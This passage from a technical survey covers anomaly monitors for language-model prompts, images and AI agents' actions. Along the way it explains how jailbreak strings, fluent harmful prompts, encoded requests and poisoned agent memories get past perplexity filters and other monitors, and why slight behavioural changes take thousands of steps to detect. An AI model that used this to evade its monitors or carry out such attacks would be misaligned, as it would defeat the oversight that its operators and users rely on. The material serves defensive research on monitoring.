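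The networks learned to predict sequences from generators whose constants they had never seen. To get more than 90% of their predictions right, they needed about ½√m outputs from a generator with m possible hidden states. That is 128 outputs for 2¹⁶ states and 1,024 for 2²², the largest size tested. With 2²⁰ or more states, training failed within the available budget unless the networks had first learned smaller generators. NumPy's default generator has 2¹²⁸ states, so a network would need about 9 quintillion outputs if the trend continued.

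*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers can predict generators with up to 2³² states, provided the generators do not scramble their output and have the same number of states as in training. In both studies, the networks had trained on the family of generators they were tested on. A monitor trained only on healthy logs would not have that advantage.

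### What a monitor's designer has to specify

A designer therefore has to state which deviations matter, what the records must contain, and how much computation the monitor can use. For the identifiers in the running example, this could look as follows:

| Deviation | What the record must contain | What the monitor must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Generator stuck on zero | the identifier | one comparison |
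| Copy of an earlier identifier | earlier identifiers | a search through them |
| Seed from a short list, as at Debian | the identifier and the generator's version | every output that the listed seeds can produce |
| Strong generator with a seed known to an attacker | the identifiers and the seed | the generator's output, which is infeasible to recognise without the seed |

These choices also affect the false positive rate. If the monitor compares each 32-bit identifier with the last million, a healthy one matches by chance about 1 time in 4,300, far more often than the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson's example required. Comparing it with only the last 1,024 reduces the rate to about 1 in 4 million, but misses older copies. With 128-bit identifiers, the monitor could search a much longer history with almost no false alarms.

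The designer may decide that a deletion matters only if no user requested it. The log must then include users' requests, and the monitor must be able to determine whether a request written in ordinary language covers the deletion.

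## Monitoring the inputs of a model

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that finds apparently meaningless strings of text that can make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings looked nothing like ordinary writing, so an obvious defence was to compute how probable each prompt is under a language model and block the least probable ones.

### The perplexity filters of 2023

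These filters use perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. A text with a perplexity of 1,000 has an average surprisal of 9.97 bits per token, so its tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts made with the search program and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, while attack prompts are always fairly long because the string follows a complete request.

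They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and its published score implies about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. Most of those prompts came from datasets of complete instructions and passages, so real traffic would probably produce more false alarms.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters on five small chat models. One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other computes it for each window of ten tokens and raises an alarm if any window scores too high. The whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the attacks, and the windowed filter missed none. On ordinary instructions, the false positive rate averaged 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed one,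 and individual rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% across models and filters. If one prompt in 10,000 carries an attack string, a rate of 8.9% means about 890 false alarms for each real attack. Jain and colleagues considered blocking so many harmless requests untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

Jain and colleagues also set the search program to favor low perplexity. The strings it produced then passed the whole-prompt filter almost every time and the windowed filter about one time in five, but they had lost most of their effect on the chatbots. This result applies to the search methods of 2023, and Jain and colleagues left open whether stronger methods would do better.

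Harmful prompts written in fluent language pass perplexity filters. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) confirmed this in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit in which a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records.

### What perplexity tests, and where to set the threshold

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) explains that perplexity is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a sequence of tokens came from the reference model or from uniformly random draws. Random draws give every text of the same length the same probability. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this is a surprisal of 15.6 bits per token. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations therefore depends only on the text's surprisal under the model. This makes a perplexity filter a test for randomness, and a random access key is close to what it detects best.

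The threshold can come from several kinds of data. Alon and Kamfonas tuned theirs on known attacks. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. None of those requests can therefore trigger the filter, so it detects strange wording, not harm. Neither method sets the false positive rate on ordinary traffic to a chosen level.

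The 2025 paper instead set its threshold using real conversations with chatbots. It studied fingerprints, which are secret queries that a model's owner can use to prove somebody has copied the model. Whoever runs the copy can avoid exposure by refusing queries with high perplexity. Perplexity separated 128 machine-made fingerprints almost perfectly from the users' queries.

Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic controls the overall rate of false alarms, but not whose prompts trigger them. Suppose the filter flags 1% of all prompts, and 2% of prompts are in a language that its model was barely trained on. If all the flagged prompts are in that language, the filter flags half of the prompts written in it.

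### Harmless prompts that score high

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in harmless prompts that contained code, mathematical expressions, words from other languages, misspelled English or irregular symbols. Single words and short phrases also tended to have high perplexity. Some one-word prompts, such as "yes" and "continue", had no defined perplexity because the calculation needs at least one earlier token. These prompts make sense as replies in a conversation, so a filter that also reads the earlier conversation could predict them much better.

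Typing errors have a large effect on short prompts. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045, which is above the threshold of 997. "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has a perplexity of only 237.

Length has the reverse effect on a strange passage inside a long prompt, because the ordinary tokens lower the average. Suppose 16 tokens of gibberish have a surprisal of 12 bits each, which is a perplexity of 4,096, and the other 184 tokens have a surprisal of 4 bits each. The average is 4.64 bits, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 25. Such gibberish would have to make up about three quarters of the prompt to raise its perplexity above 1,000.

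Windows remove most of this dilution but create more opportunities for false alarms. A 2,000-token document contains 200 non-overlapping ten-token windows. If one harmless window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, the filter flags 18% of harmless documents of that length. A threshold that works for short questions can therefore produce too many false alarms on long files.

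*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to documents retrieved for a language model, some of which an attacker may have planted. Perplexity over the whole text was ineffective there, so the method divides each text into two parts, compares their perplexities and also checks the higher of the two. The comparison helps when a planted passage is less fluent than the text around it, but a harmless document that ends with a block of code can show the same contrast.

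### A prompt with a random key

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot why a program cannot connect to a service, and pastes in the program's settings. The settings include a 128-bit access key written as 32 hexadecimal characters, which the tokenizer splits into 16 two-character tokens. At each of these positions, the monitor's model assigns a probability of 1/256 to each of the 256 possible pairs of hexadecimal characters, so each token has a surprisal of 8 bits. The other 184 tokens have an average surprisal of 4 bits, which also matches their expected surprisal under the model.

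In another prompt, 16 common words in random order replace the key. Each word has a surprisal of 8 bits, but the expected surprisal under the model's predictions is 4 bits.

| 16-token passage | Surprisal (bits) | Expected (bits) | Excess (bits) | Perplexity of passage | Perplexity of whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 64 | 64 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Random key | 128 | 128 | 0 | 256 | 20 |
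| Jumbled words | 128 | 64 | +64 | 256 | 20 |

Whole-prompt perplexity barely changes in either case. Perplexity within the passage shows that something is unusual, but any threshold that catches the jumbled words also flags the key. Subtracting the expected surprisal from each token's actual surprisal separates the two, because the expected surprisal is already high for the key.

However, the subtraction does not prevent dilution. If the excess of an ordinary token has a standard deviation of 3 bits, a total excess of 64 bits is 5.3 standard deviations for a 16-token window but only 1.5 for the whole prompt. Finding a short passage with the standardized score from the section on typicality tests therefore also requires computing the score over windows.

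### When the model's expected surprisal is wrong

The example assumed that the model knows how unpredictable a key is. In general, by the identity from the first section,

average excess = KL divergence + (entropy of the incoming text − entropy the model expects)

The excess can therefore average zero even when the model is wrong, because an overestimate of the entropy can offset the divergence.

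Subtracting the model's expected surprisal removes only the unpredictability that the model anticipates, so overconfidence causes false alarms. On text in a rare language, the model might expect 3 bits of surprisal per token when the actual average is 9. Sixteen such tokens have an excess of 96 bits, more than the jumbled words, although a fluent speaker would find nothing odd in the text.

The start of a key can cause the same problem. If the model predicts an ordinary word but the next token is a pair of hexadecimal characters, that token might have a surprisal of 14 bits when the expected surprisal was 4. Later tokens add no excess once the model predicts the format correctly. A label such as "access key" just before the key would reduce the initial jump.

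Too much expected entropy hides deviations. After a few jumbled words, a language model may spread its probability more widely over possible next words. Suppose a passage has sixteen jumbled words, each with a surprisal of 8 bits. If the expected surprisal stays at 4 bits, the total excess is 64 bits. If it rises to 8 bits after the fourth word, the remaining twelve words add nothing and the total is only 16 bits. A monitor can limit this effect by scoring a passage without the text before it, but this also removes the context that makes a key predictable.

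These errors are a reason to check the score separately on code, configuration files and each major language. An average of zero over all traffic could hide a large positive excess for one group and a negative one for another.

### Counting characters per token

Another check takes much less compute because it needs no language model. Most tokenizers assign a single token to a string that was frequent in their training data, so common words stay whole and unfamiliar strings break into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags low values. The check is meant to catch requests disguised with ciphers or encodings, which a chatbot may be able to read even if its safety filter cannot. In one example, 613 characters of English take 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter substitution,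 the same text takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

In one test, about 20,000 English prompts were each put through five standard encodings. The best threshold for telling encoded prompts from plain ones was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for every encoding, and the check worked on texts of about three tokens. Perplexity alone did not separate the encoded prompts clearly. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict. For example, text written in zeros and ones has at most about 1 bit of surprisal per character once the model predicts the format.

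For each tokenizer, accuracy was the same on four of the five encodings. This suggests that nearly all the errors came from flagging the same harmless prompts. If so, the false positive rate was 0.4% to 1.2%. Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. All the harmless prompts were in English, so the figures don't measure how often the check would flag other kinds of traffic.

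Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, and the check performed much worse on them. Zychlinski and Kainan propose adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. The monitor could then recognise such scripts and treat them separately, though they did not test encoded text in those scripts.

In the example above, the key has exactly 2 characters per token, so a windowed version of this check flags it. The jumbled words pass because reordering whole words leaves the number of characters per token almost unchanged. A check based on excess surprisal does the opposite, flagging the jumbled words and passing the key. Each check reduces the prompt to different numbers, and the developer has to decide which differences between prompts those numbers should preserve.

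### Likelihood on features instead of pixels

Monitors of images face the same decision. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first found the familiar reversal between CIFAR-10 and house numbers in a diffusion model trained on pixels. When they trained the same kind of model on features, the list of numbers that a recognition network computes for each picture, the reversal disappeared. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar improvement with flows in 2020, on a much smaller scale.

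An encoder, a network already trained on other data, converts each normal picture into features. A diffusion model learns the distribution of those features, and the monitor flags a new picture if its features have low likelihood. The normal pictures came from ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar ones came from four other sets, including close-up textures and photographs of plants and animals. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the model could then score 1,500 sets of features per second.

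The table gives the average AUROC over the four unfamiliar sets. The nearest-neighbour score is a simpler alternative that measures how far a picture's features lie from those of similar normal pictures.

| Encoder | Trained with labels? | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | no | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | no | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |
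| BiT | yes | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | no | 0.638 | 0.666 |

With ViT, the likelihood score beat every other method that used no labels for the normal pictures. Adding the classifier's predicted category raised the AUROC to 0.964, barely above the best earlier method at 0.962. But the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. With MAE, the AUROC on plants and animals was 0.414, so the likelihood score again tended to be higher for unfamiliar pictures than for normal ones. MAE learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, which may have led it to preserve visual detail at the expense of information about categories.

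ResNet-50d and BiT are convolutional networks, an older design. For these encoders, measuring distance to known examples worked better than estimating a density. Ding and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model worked less well because these encoders produce more features, over 2,000 per picture compared with 768 for ViT.

The encoder also has to suit the type of image. In a test of detecting tumours after training only on healthy tissue, an encoder trained on microscope images gave an AUROC of 0.894, while DINO, trained on ordinary photographs, gave 0.613. The input images contained the same information in both cases, but DINO's features preserved much less of what distinguishes a tumour.

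### Whether these methods answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures come from the task itself and that better scores cannot fix them. A monitor should estimate whether an input came from a different source than the training data. But a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known categories, and feature distance measures whether the classifier responds to the input unusually. Both can be low for an unfamiliar input.

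In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. Feature distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. Uncertainty can instead cause false alarms when a familiar photograph shows several objects, because the network is rightly unsure which label to choose. In tests of 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar ones.

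To separate the causes, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unfamiliar pictures. A real monitor could not be trained this way because it would not have examples of the unfamiliar pictures. Even with the largest network tested, the classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on the hardest set. This shows that much of the relevant information was hard to recover. It does not show that the error is irreducible for any method based on features, as they claim, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

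A larger part of the error came from features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of a standard distance measure by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the unfamiliar pictures, and directions that helped detect one unfamiliar set made others harder to detect. This is a practical form of the impossibility result in the previous section.

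The same objection applies to estimates of reducible uncertainty. This uncertainty shrinks as a classifier sees more normal data, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection based on reducible uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

The critique also applies to likelihood, because a worse model of normal data can detect a particular deviation better than a perfect one (see the previous section).

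The two papers disagree about whether a better model of features gives better detection. Ding and colleagues found that it did when they varied the size and training of diffusion models on DINOv2 features. Li, Lu and colleagues modelled ResNet-50 features with a Gaussian for each category, and found that detection improved steadily when they worsened the fit by ignoring correlations between features. Both results can be correct, because the experiments used different encoders, models and unfamiliar pictures. Ignoring the correlations also changes how much weight each direction receives, which may have reduced the influence of irrelevant features.

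### Modelling only the attributes that matter

Li, Lu and colleagues recommend modelling a coarser description of the input that keeps the attributes needed for the task and, ideally, nothing else. Their example is a set of pictures of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, as are the breeds within each species. A model of breeds gives each dog a surprisal of 10.97 bits and each cat 4.32, so every dog looks 100 times as improbable as any cat. This difference is a nuisance if the aim is to detect other animals. A model of species alone gives dogs and cats 1 bit each, and an animal of any other species stands out.

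The coarser model cannot detect a new breed of dog, though, so a breeder looking for unusual dogs would need the information it discards.

Typicality tests involve the same choice. The centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is extremely unusual if the monitor measures distance from it, but looks ordinary if the monitor averages the coordinates, because normal points also have an average close to 0.

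Engineers often train encoders to ignore blur, noise and changes of lighting, so that a recognition system keeps working when conditions vary. As a result, a monitor that reads the encoder's features may miss a failing camera, even if it detects new objects well. Detecting sensor faults might require a separate monitor on the pixels. Li, Lu and colleagues therefore advise deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it.

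A monitor could replace every 32-character hexadecimal string in a prompt with a marker meaning "key" before computing surprisal. The developer's settings file would then score much like ordinary text, even under a model that predicts keys badly. But the monitor could no longer distinguish a random key from a message encoded in the same characters, or notice that a key was all zeros.

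## Monitoring the actions of an agent

A record of an agent's actions mixes choices that matter with fields that nobody could predict. The clearest measurement of how much this mixture weakens detection comes from monitoring people. Angdembay's insider-threat detector, described in the first section, ranked simulated incident days far better when it averaged surprisal over only the workers' behaviour, without their profiles.

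### Using a field to predict without scoring it

The overall score averages the profile score and the behaviour score, weighted by the number of tokens in each part. An invented example with equal token counts shows how the profile can distort the ranking.

| Day | Profile (bits per token) | Behaviour (bits per token) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker X, normal day | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Worker Y, normal day | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
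| Worker Y, incident day | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Worker X has an uncommon job, so X's normal day scores higher overall than worker Y's incident day. Scoring only behaviour ranks Y's incident day highest.

The model can still read the profile, and it should. In a separate experiment, Angdembay gave each insider's incident days another worker's profile and left the recorded behaviour unchanged. The surprisal of that same behaviour rose by 0.22 bits per token on average. For the same language model before its training on workplace logs, the swap made almost no difference. The detector had therefore learned to expect different behaviour from different kinds of worker. Surprisal splits accordingly:

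surprisal of the whole record = surprisal of the profile + surprisal of the behaviour given the profile

A behaviour monitor needs only the last term. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a profile is its task, tool list and log format. The monitor should use these inputs to predict the agent's actions, without adding the inputs' own surprisal to the score.

### Comparing a worker with others or with the same worker

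When Angdembay pooled the days of all workers, 99.53% of the pairs compared one person's incident day with another person's normal day. If a detector went from ranking each insider's own days at random to ranking them perfectly, with all other comparisons unchanged, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.002. An analyst reviewing one worker's alerts needs to know which of that worker's days are unusual, and the pooled AUROC barely measures how well a detector identifies them.

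When each insider's incident days were compared only with that insider's normal days, scoring behaviour alone raised the AUROC by 0.17 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.21). Scoring profile fields alone gave an AUROC of 0.523 in this comparison, barely better than guessing.

Comparisons between people can also distort the explanation of an alert. Angdembay selected five internal features of the model that were more active on insiders' incident days than in a group without insiders. A single insider accounted for 83% of one feature's activity, so that feature may describe that person more than misuse.

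Comparing workers only with their own past behavior also has weaknesses. A worker who has copied files since the first day has no innocent period to compare with, and neither does a newly installed agent. In these cases, other agents doing the same task can serve as the baseline. The evidence comes from simulated workers with scripted incidents, and real misuse may be harder to separate from ordinary work.

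### Accepting the most likely events

Computer logs pose the same problem, since most entries contain values such as times and addresses. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents a log monitor that separates these values from the fixed text of each entry. The fixed text, such as "Took * seconds to build instance", becomes a log key, and the values go to a separate model for that key. A neural network reads the most recent keys and assigns a probability to every possible next key. DeepLog flags the next key unless it is among the g most likely.

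This rule allows for ordinary variation. After an attempt to connect to another computer, the log may show either a connection or a wait for a response, and DeepLog treats both as normal even if one is much rarer.

But ranking events discards most of the information in their probabilities. In the running example, a monitor with g set to 2 accepts reads and writes and flags every deletion. An agent that only writes would never be flagged, even though 100 writes in a row have a surprisal of 332 bits, compared with an expected 48 bits for 100 steps. The right value of g also depends on the situation. If 1,000 events are equally likely to come next, a monitor that accepts only the ten highest-ranked events will flag 99% of normal events. If one event is almost certain, the same monitor will also accept nine others that almost never happen.

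Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on less than 1% of the entries in a log from the Hadoop distributed file system and reported almost 100% accuracy on the rest. However, *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that the 575,061 sequences in this benchmark include only 26,814 different ones. Each occurs about 21 times on average, so a small training sample can cover much of the test. The study also compared DeepLog with a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around normal examples. Each method was more accurate on two of the other logs.

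### Averaging the most surprising positions

A monitor can score a long record using token probabilities without diluting a short attack. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026) does this for the network inside a car. A language model learns to predict the fields of normal data packets, and the monitor scores windows of up to ten packets. It averages the surprise of only the most surprising 5% of tokens (12 in a full window), and separately of the most surprising 3% (7 in a full window).

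Raw averages are not comparable across types of traffic, because normal clock-synchronization messages are far harder to predict than most other messages. Kim and Jeong therefore subtract each protocol's normal mean and divide by its normal standard deviation. Both unusually high and unusually low results count as suspicious. The AUROC was 0.9987 in the main experiment and averaged 0.9939 over five more training runs.

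One attack, which injects valid video frames, was much harder to catch than the others. It mainly disturbs a timestamp and some counters, and the timestamp is already so unpredictable in normal traffic that the attack barely raises the timestamp's surprisal. The monitor missed 16% of windows containing this attack, while an earlier detector built on hand-designed features missed 2%. The same fields also caused many false alarms, 61% of which came from two video streams. Lowering the threshold to catch the missed windows would have added about two false alarms for each window recovered.

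Averaging the top tokens doesn't remove irreducible randomness and may select for it. Suppose the 12 most surprising tokens in a log window all belong to random identifiers and each have 8 bits of surprisal. If a deletion with 9.97 bits replaces one of them, the average rises only from 8 to 8.16. If the 12 tokens had 1 bit each, the deletion would raise the average to 1.75. A monitor that subtracts the expected surprisal before choosing the top tokens avoids this problem, because the identifiers then have zero excess surprisal.

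### Detectors built for language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built detectors that examine a language-model agent's tool calls and sometimes its written reasoning. None of the three detectors described here scores surprisal directly.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) learns rules from logs of normal tool calls. The method works out which tools normally follow which and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, a clinic's agent may refer patients to orthopaedics if they have knee or arm pain. The monitor flags any run that contains a new unit or one whose conditions do not hold.

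*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model with 4 billion parameters on labelled examples of normal and faulty runs. The model's task is to detect faulty runs and identify the first faulty step in each. The faults include wrong tool calls, pointless loops and carrying on after the task is finished.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network only on normal runs. The network learns to match each task with its own sequence of steps and to reconstruct that sequence. A poor match or reconstruction suggests a fault.

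The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). F1 is high only if both are high. For TrajAD, the score is the average of the F1 for normal runs and the F1 for faulty runs.

| Detector | How the anomalies arose | F1 | F1 of a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | abnormal tasks or tool responses, and small changes to normal ones | 0.965 | 0.850, the same language model without the rules |
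| TrajAD | a language model inserted an error and then completed the run | 0.818 | 0.704, the best untrained model |
| Trajectory Guard | GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps | 0.92 | 0.95, a larger language model as judge |

Trajectory Guard was less accurate than the best judge but took 32 milliseconds per run, while the judges took more than 550. Standard anomaly detectors applied to an average of the steps did far worse than Trajectory Guard, scoring at most 0.69. Averaging hides one wrong step among many normal ones, as it hides gibberish in a long prompt.

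All three main tests used synthetic anomalies, which can contain clues that real faults lack. One possible clue is length. In TraceAegis's clinic data, normal runs average 4.67 steps, while the two kinds of abnormal run average 3.41 and 6.63. Trajectory Guard inserted steps, which also makes runs longer. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote everything after the inserted error, so a change of style could reveal the error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that models could name the faulty step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it. On a stricter measure that also compared the content of the error, TrajAD scored 53.75% and no untrained model exceeded 9.07%.

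TrajAD generalized to a new kind of task. A version trained without any tasks in simulated physical environments scored 0.831 on them, almost as high a score as that of the version trained on them. But the same procedure created the faults in both the training and test tasks, so TrajAD may have relied on clues the procedure left behind.

Some evidence comes from less artificial cases. In Advani's tests, the detector caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. These sets contain no normal runs, so they cannot measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have caught 100%. TraceAegis was tested on attacks that people had designed too, but against an agent in real use. Staff at a technology company attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 runs in which they had disturbed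 the sequence of steps.

The false positive rates are high for continuous monitoring. TraceAegis's best result on the clinic agent implies that it flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs, or 3.3%. If one run in 1,000 is bad, TraceAegis would raise about 35 false alarms for each correct one. Trajectory Guard's figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%.

Once TraceAegis has learned from a run that one tool may follow another, later data cannot remove that permission. A single bad run among the normal ones could therefore make its pattern permanently acceptable.

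### Measuring normal variation with repeated runs

A monitor needs a measure of how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that correct behaviour for an agent is often a distribution, because the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable results. They call for tests that check properties of repeated runs instead of expecting one fixed output.

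Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times. The temperature setting controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini (about seven different answers in 30 runs) and 9% for a small Llama model. Slightly rewording the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different.

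These were single answers from two small models, and any change of wording counted as a difference. An agent may phrase its reasoning differently every time and still make the same tool calls, so repeated runs are most useful if the monitor's owner compares the fields the monitor will score.

The runs should also come from the same task. Suppose an agent only reads in one task and only writes in another, and both tasks are equally common. Its choice of tool has 1 bit of entropy across both tasks but none within either. If the agent writes during the reading task, a monitor that doesn't condition on the task would assign the write 1 bit of surprisal, exactly the expected amount, while one that does would assign it a probability near zero.

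Estimating how often an agent takes a rare action requires many runs. If an agent deletes nothing in 300 runs of a task, its owner can be 95% confident that it deletes something in fewer than 1% of runs. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the owner needs about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

Test results can also go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with a memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it. Variation also behaves differently over a chain of steps than in a single answer, because each output becomes the next input. The paper recommends measuring the baseline again during use and setting conditions under which old test results expire.

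### Testing the effect of one memory

Repeated runs can show that behaviour has changed, but not why. An agent may, for example, retrieve several stored notes before it acts, and an attacker may have planted one of them. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, find the responsible note by intervention:

1. Restore the agent to its state just before an action.
2. Let it continue with all its retrieved memories.
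3. Restore it again, neutralize one memory and let it continue. A language model does the neutralizing, by removing any suspected instruction and keeping the harmless facts.
4. Check whether the action changed, an attack or a rule violation disappeared, or a failed task succeeded.
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take a majority vote on each of these four outcomes.

Both continuations start from the same state and use the same random seed, so most of the ordinary variation cancels. Taking a majority vote over three comparisons removes more of it. If the comparisons were independent and chance alone changed the action in 20% of them, the majority would still show a change 10.4% of the time.

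Pan and colleagues illustrate the advantage over surprisal with an agent that books flights. One of its memories has high perplexity but is harmless. Another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment details to an attacker. Neutralizing the second memory is the only change that prevents the theft. This is only an illustration, and their detection experiments do not include a perplexity detector.

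Replaying a run for every memory is too slow for live use, so DriftGuard trains a smaller model to predict the replays' results from what the agent knows before it acts. On three collections of poisoned memories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, this model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.94 and 0.83, compared with 0.80, 0.85 and 0.73 for the best prompted language model. On the first collection, removing the history of the run lowered DriftGuard's AUROC to 0.87, and shuffling the history lowered it to 0.71, so the danger of a memory depends on when the agent retrieves it.

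In the hardest collection, only 4.1% of the memories were harmful. At a false positive rate of 10%, DriftGuard caught 55% of them, so about one alarm in five was correct. The method also changes only one memory at a time. If two planted notes contain the same instruction, neutralizing either one alone may change nothing, so both would appear harmless.

### Accumulating evidence over many steps

Many changes are too slight to detect in one step. In the car network, Kim and Jeong average the scores of 63 neighbouring windows. This averaging reduced the share of windows with injected video frames that the monitor missed from 97% to 16%. But the average includes 31 later windows, so the alarm comes late. Averaging over 127 windows lowered the AUROC to 0.9924, which suggests a long average can blur short attacks.

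A running likelihood ratio avoids choosing a window. Let p be the monitor's model of normal behaviour and r a reference model of a suspected change. The ratio starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by r(x) / p(x), where x is what the agent did and both probabilities take account of everything before it. If p is correct, the average of the next factor is

Σ p(x) × r(x) / p(x) = Σ r(x) = 1

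so the ratio is expected to stay where it is. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and stops as soon as the ratio reaches 1/α, or at some deadline if that comes first. The average ratio at that point is still 1. It is at least 1/α in every run that raised an alarm and never negative in the others, so at most a share α of normal runs can have raised one. Because this is true for every deadline, it is also true without one:

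P(the ratio ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality. It extends the code-length guarantee, which covers a single test of a finished record, to a monitor that tests the record after every step. With ordinary tests, repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, applied independently to each of 1,000 steps, raises at least one false alarm in 63% of normal runs. Similarly, a monitor that checks after every step whether a record's total excess surprisal is more than three standard deviations from zero will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

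The time to detection depends on how much evidence each step provides. Limiting the false alarm probability to 0.001 requires log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of evidence, which takes about 100 steps at an average of 0.1 bits per step. The average is largest when r describes the new behaviour exactly, and it then equals the KL divergence from the new behaviour to the normal one.

In the running example, an agent that starts deleting in one step out of ten provides 0.53 bits per step, so detection takes about 19 steps. Each deletion adds 6.64 bits, each read subtracts 0.17 and writes add nothing, so the alarm sounds at the second deletion if no more than 19 reads come before it. An agent that only doubles its deletion rate, from one to two in 1,000 steps, provides 0.00056 bits per step. Detection then takes about 18,000 steps, by which time the agent has made about 36 deletions.

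A monitor can watch for several changes at once by averaging their ratios, because the average still starts at 1 and is not expected to grow. If the monitor weights two references equally, it needs at most 1 extra bit to detect either change.

A long period of normal behaviour delays the detection of a later change. With the reference for frequent deletions, the ratio falls by about 0.14 bits per normal step. After 1,000 normal steps it has fallen by 145 bits, and a real change would take almost 300 steps to detect. The monitor can restart the ratio at 1 for each task, so the guarantee covers each task separately. It can also reset the ratio to 1 whenever the ratio falls below 1. False alarms then become certain in the long run, but the average wait for one is at least 1/α steps.

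### When the model of normal behaviour is wrong

Ville's inequality assumes that p is correct. Suppose the monitor expects one deletion in 1,000 steps, but the healthy agent makes two. Each step then multiplies the ratio for the frequent-deletion reference by 1.10 on average, so its expected value grows and the false-alarm limit of one in 1,000 no longer holds. Raising the ratio to the power 0.81 brings the average factor back to about 1 and gives a weaker limit of about one in 270.

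Larger errors in p, the model of normal behaviour, make a false alarm certain in a long enough run. The average evidence per step is the divergence from actual behaviour to p minus the divergence from actual behaviour to the reference r. If a healthy agent's behaviour is closer to r than to p, this average is positive and the ratio grows without limit. A flexible reference that learns during the run is especially likely to cause this, because it will eventually fit the healthy agent better than an imperfect fixed p does. An advantage of 0.01 bits per step adds up to 10 bits after 1,000 steps.

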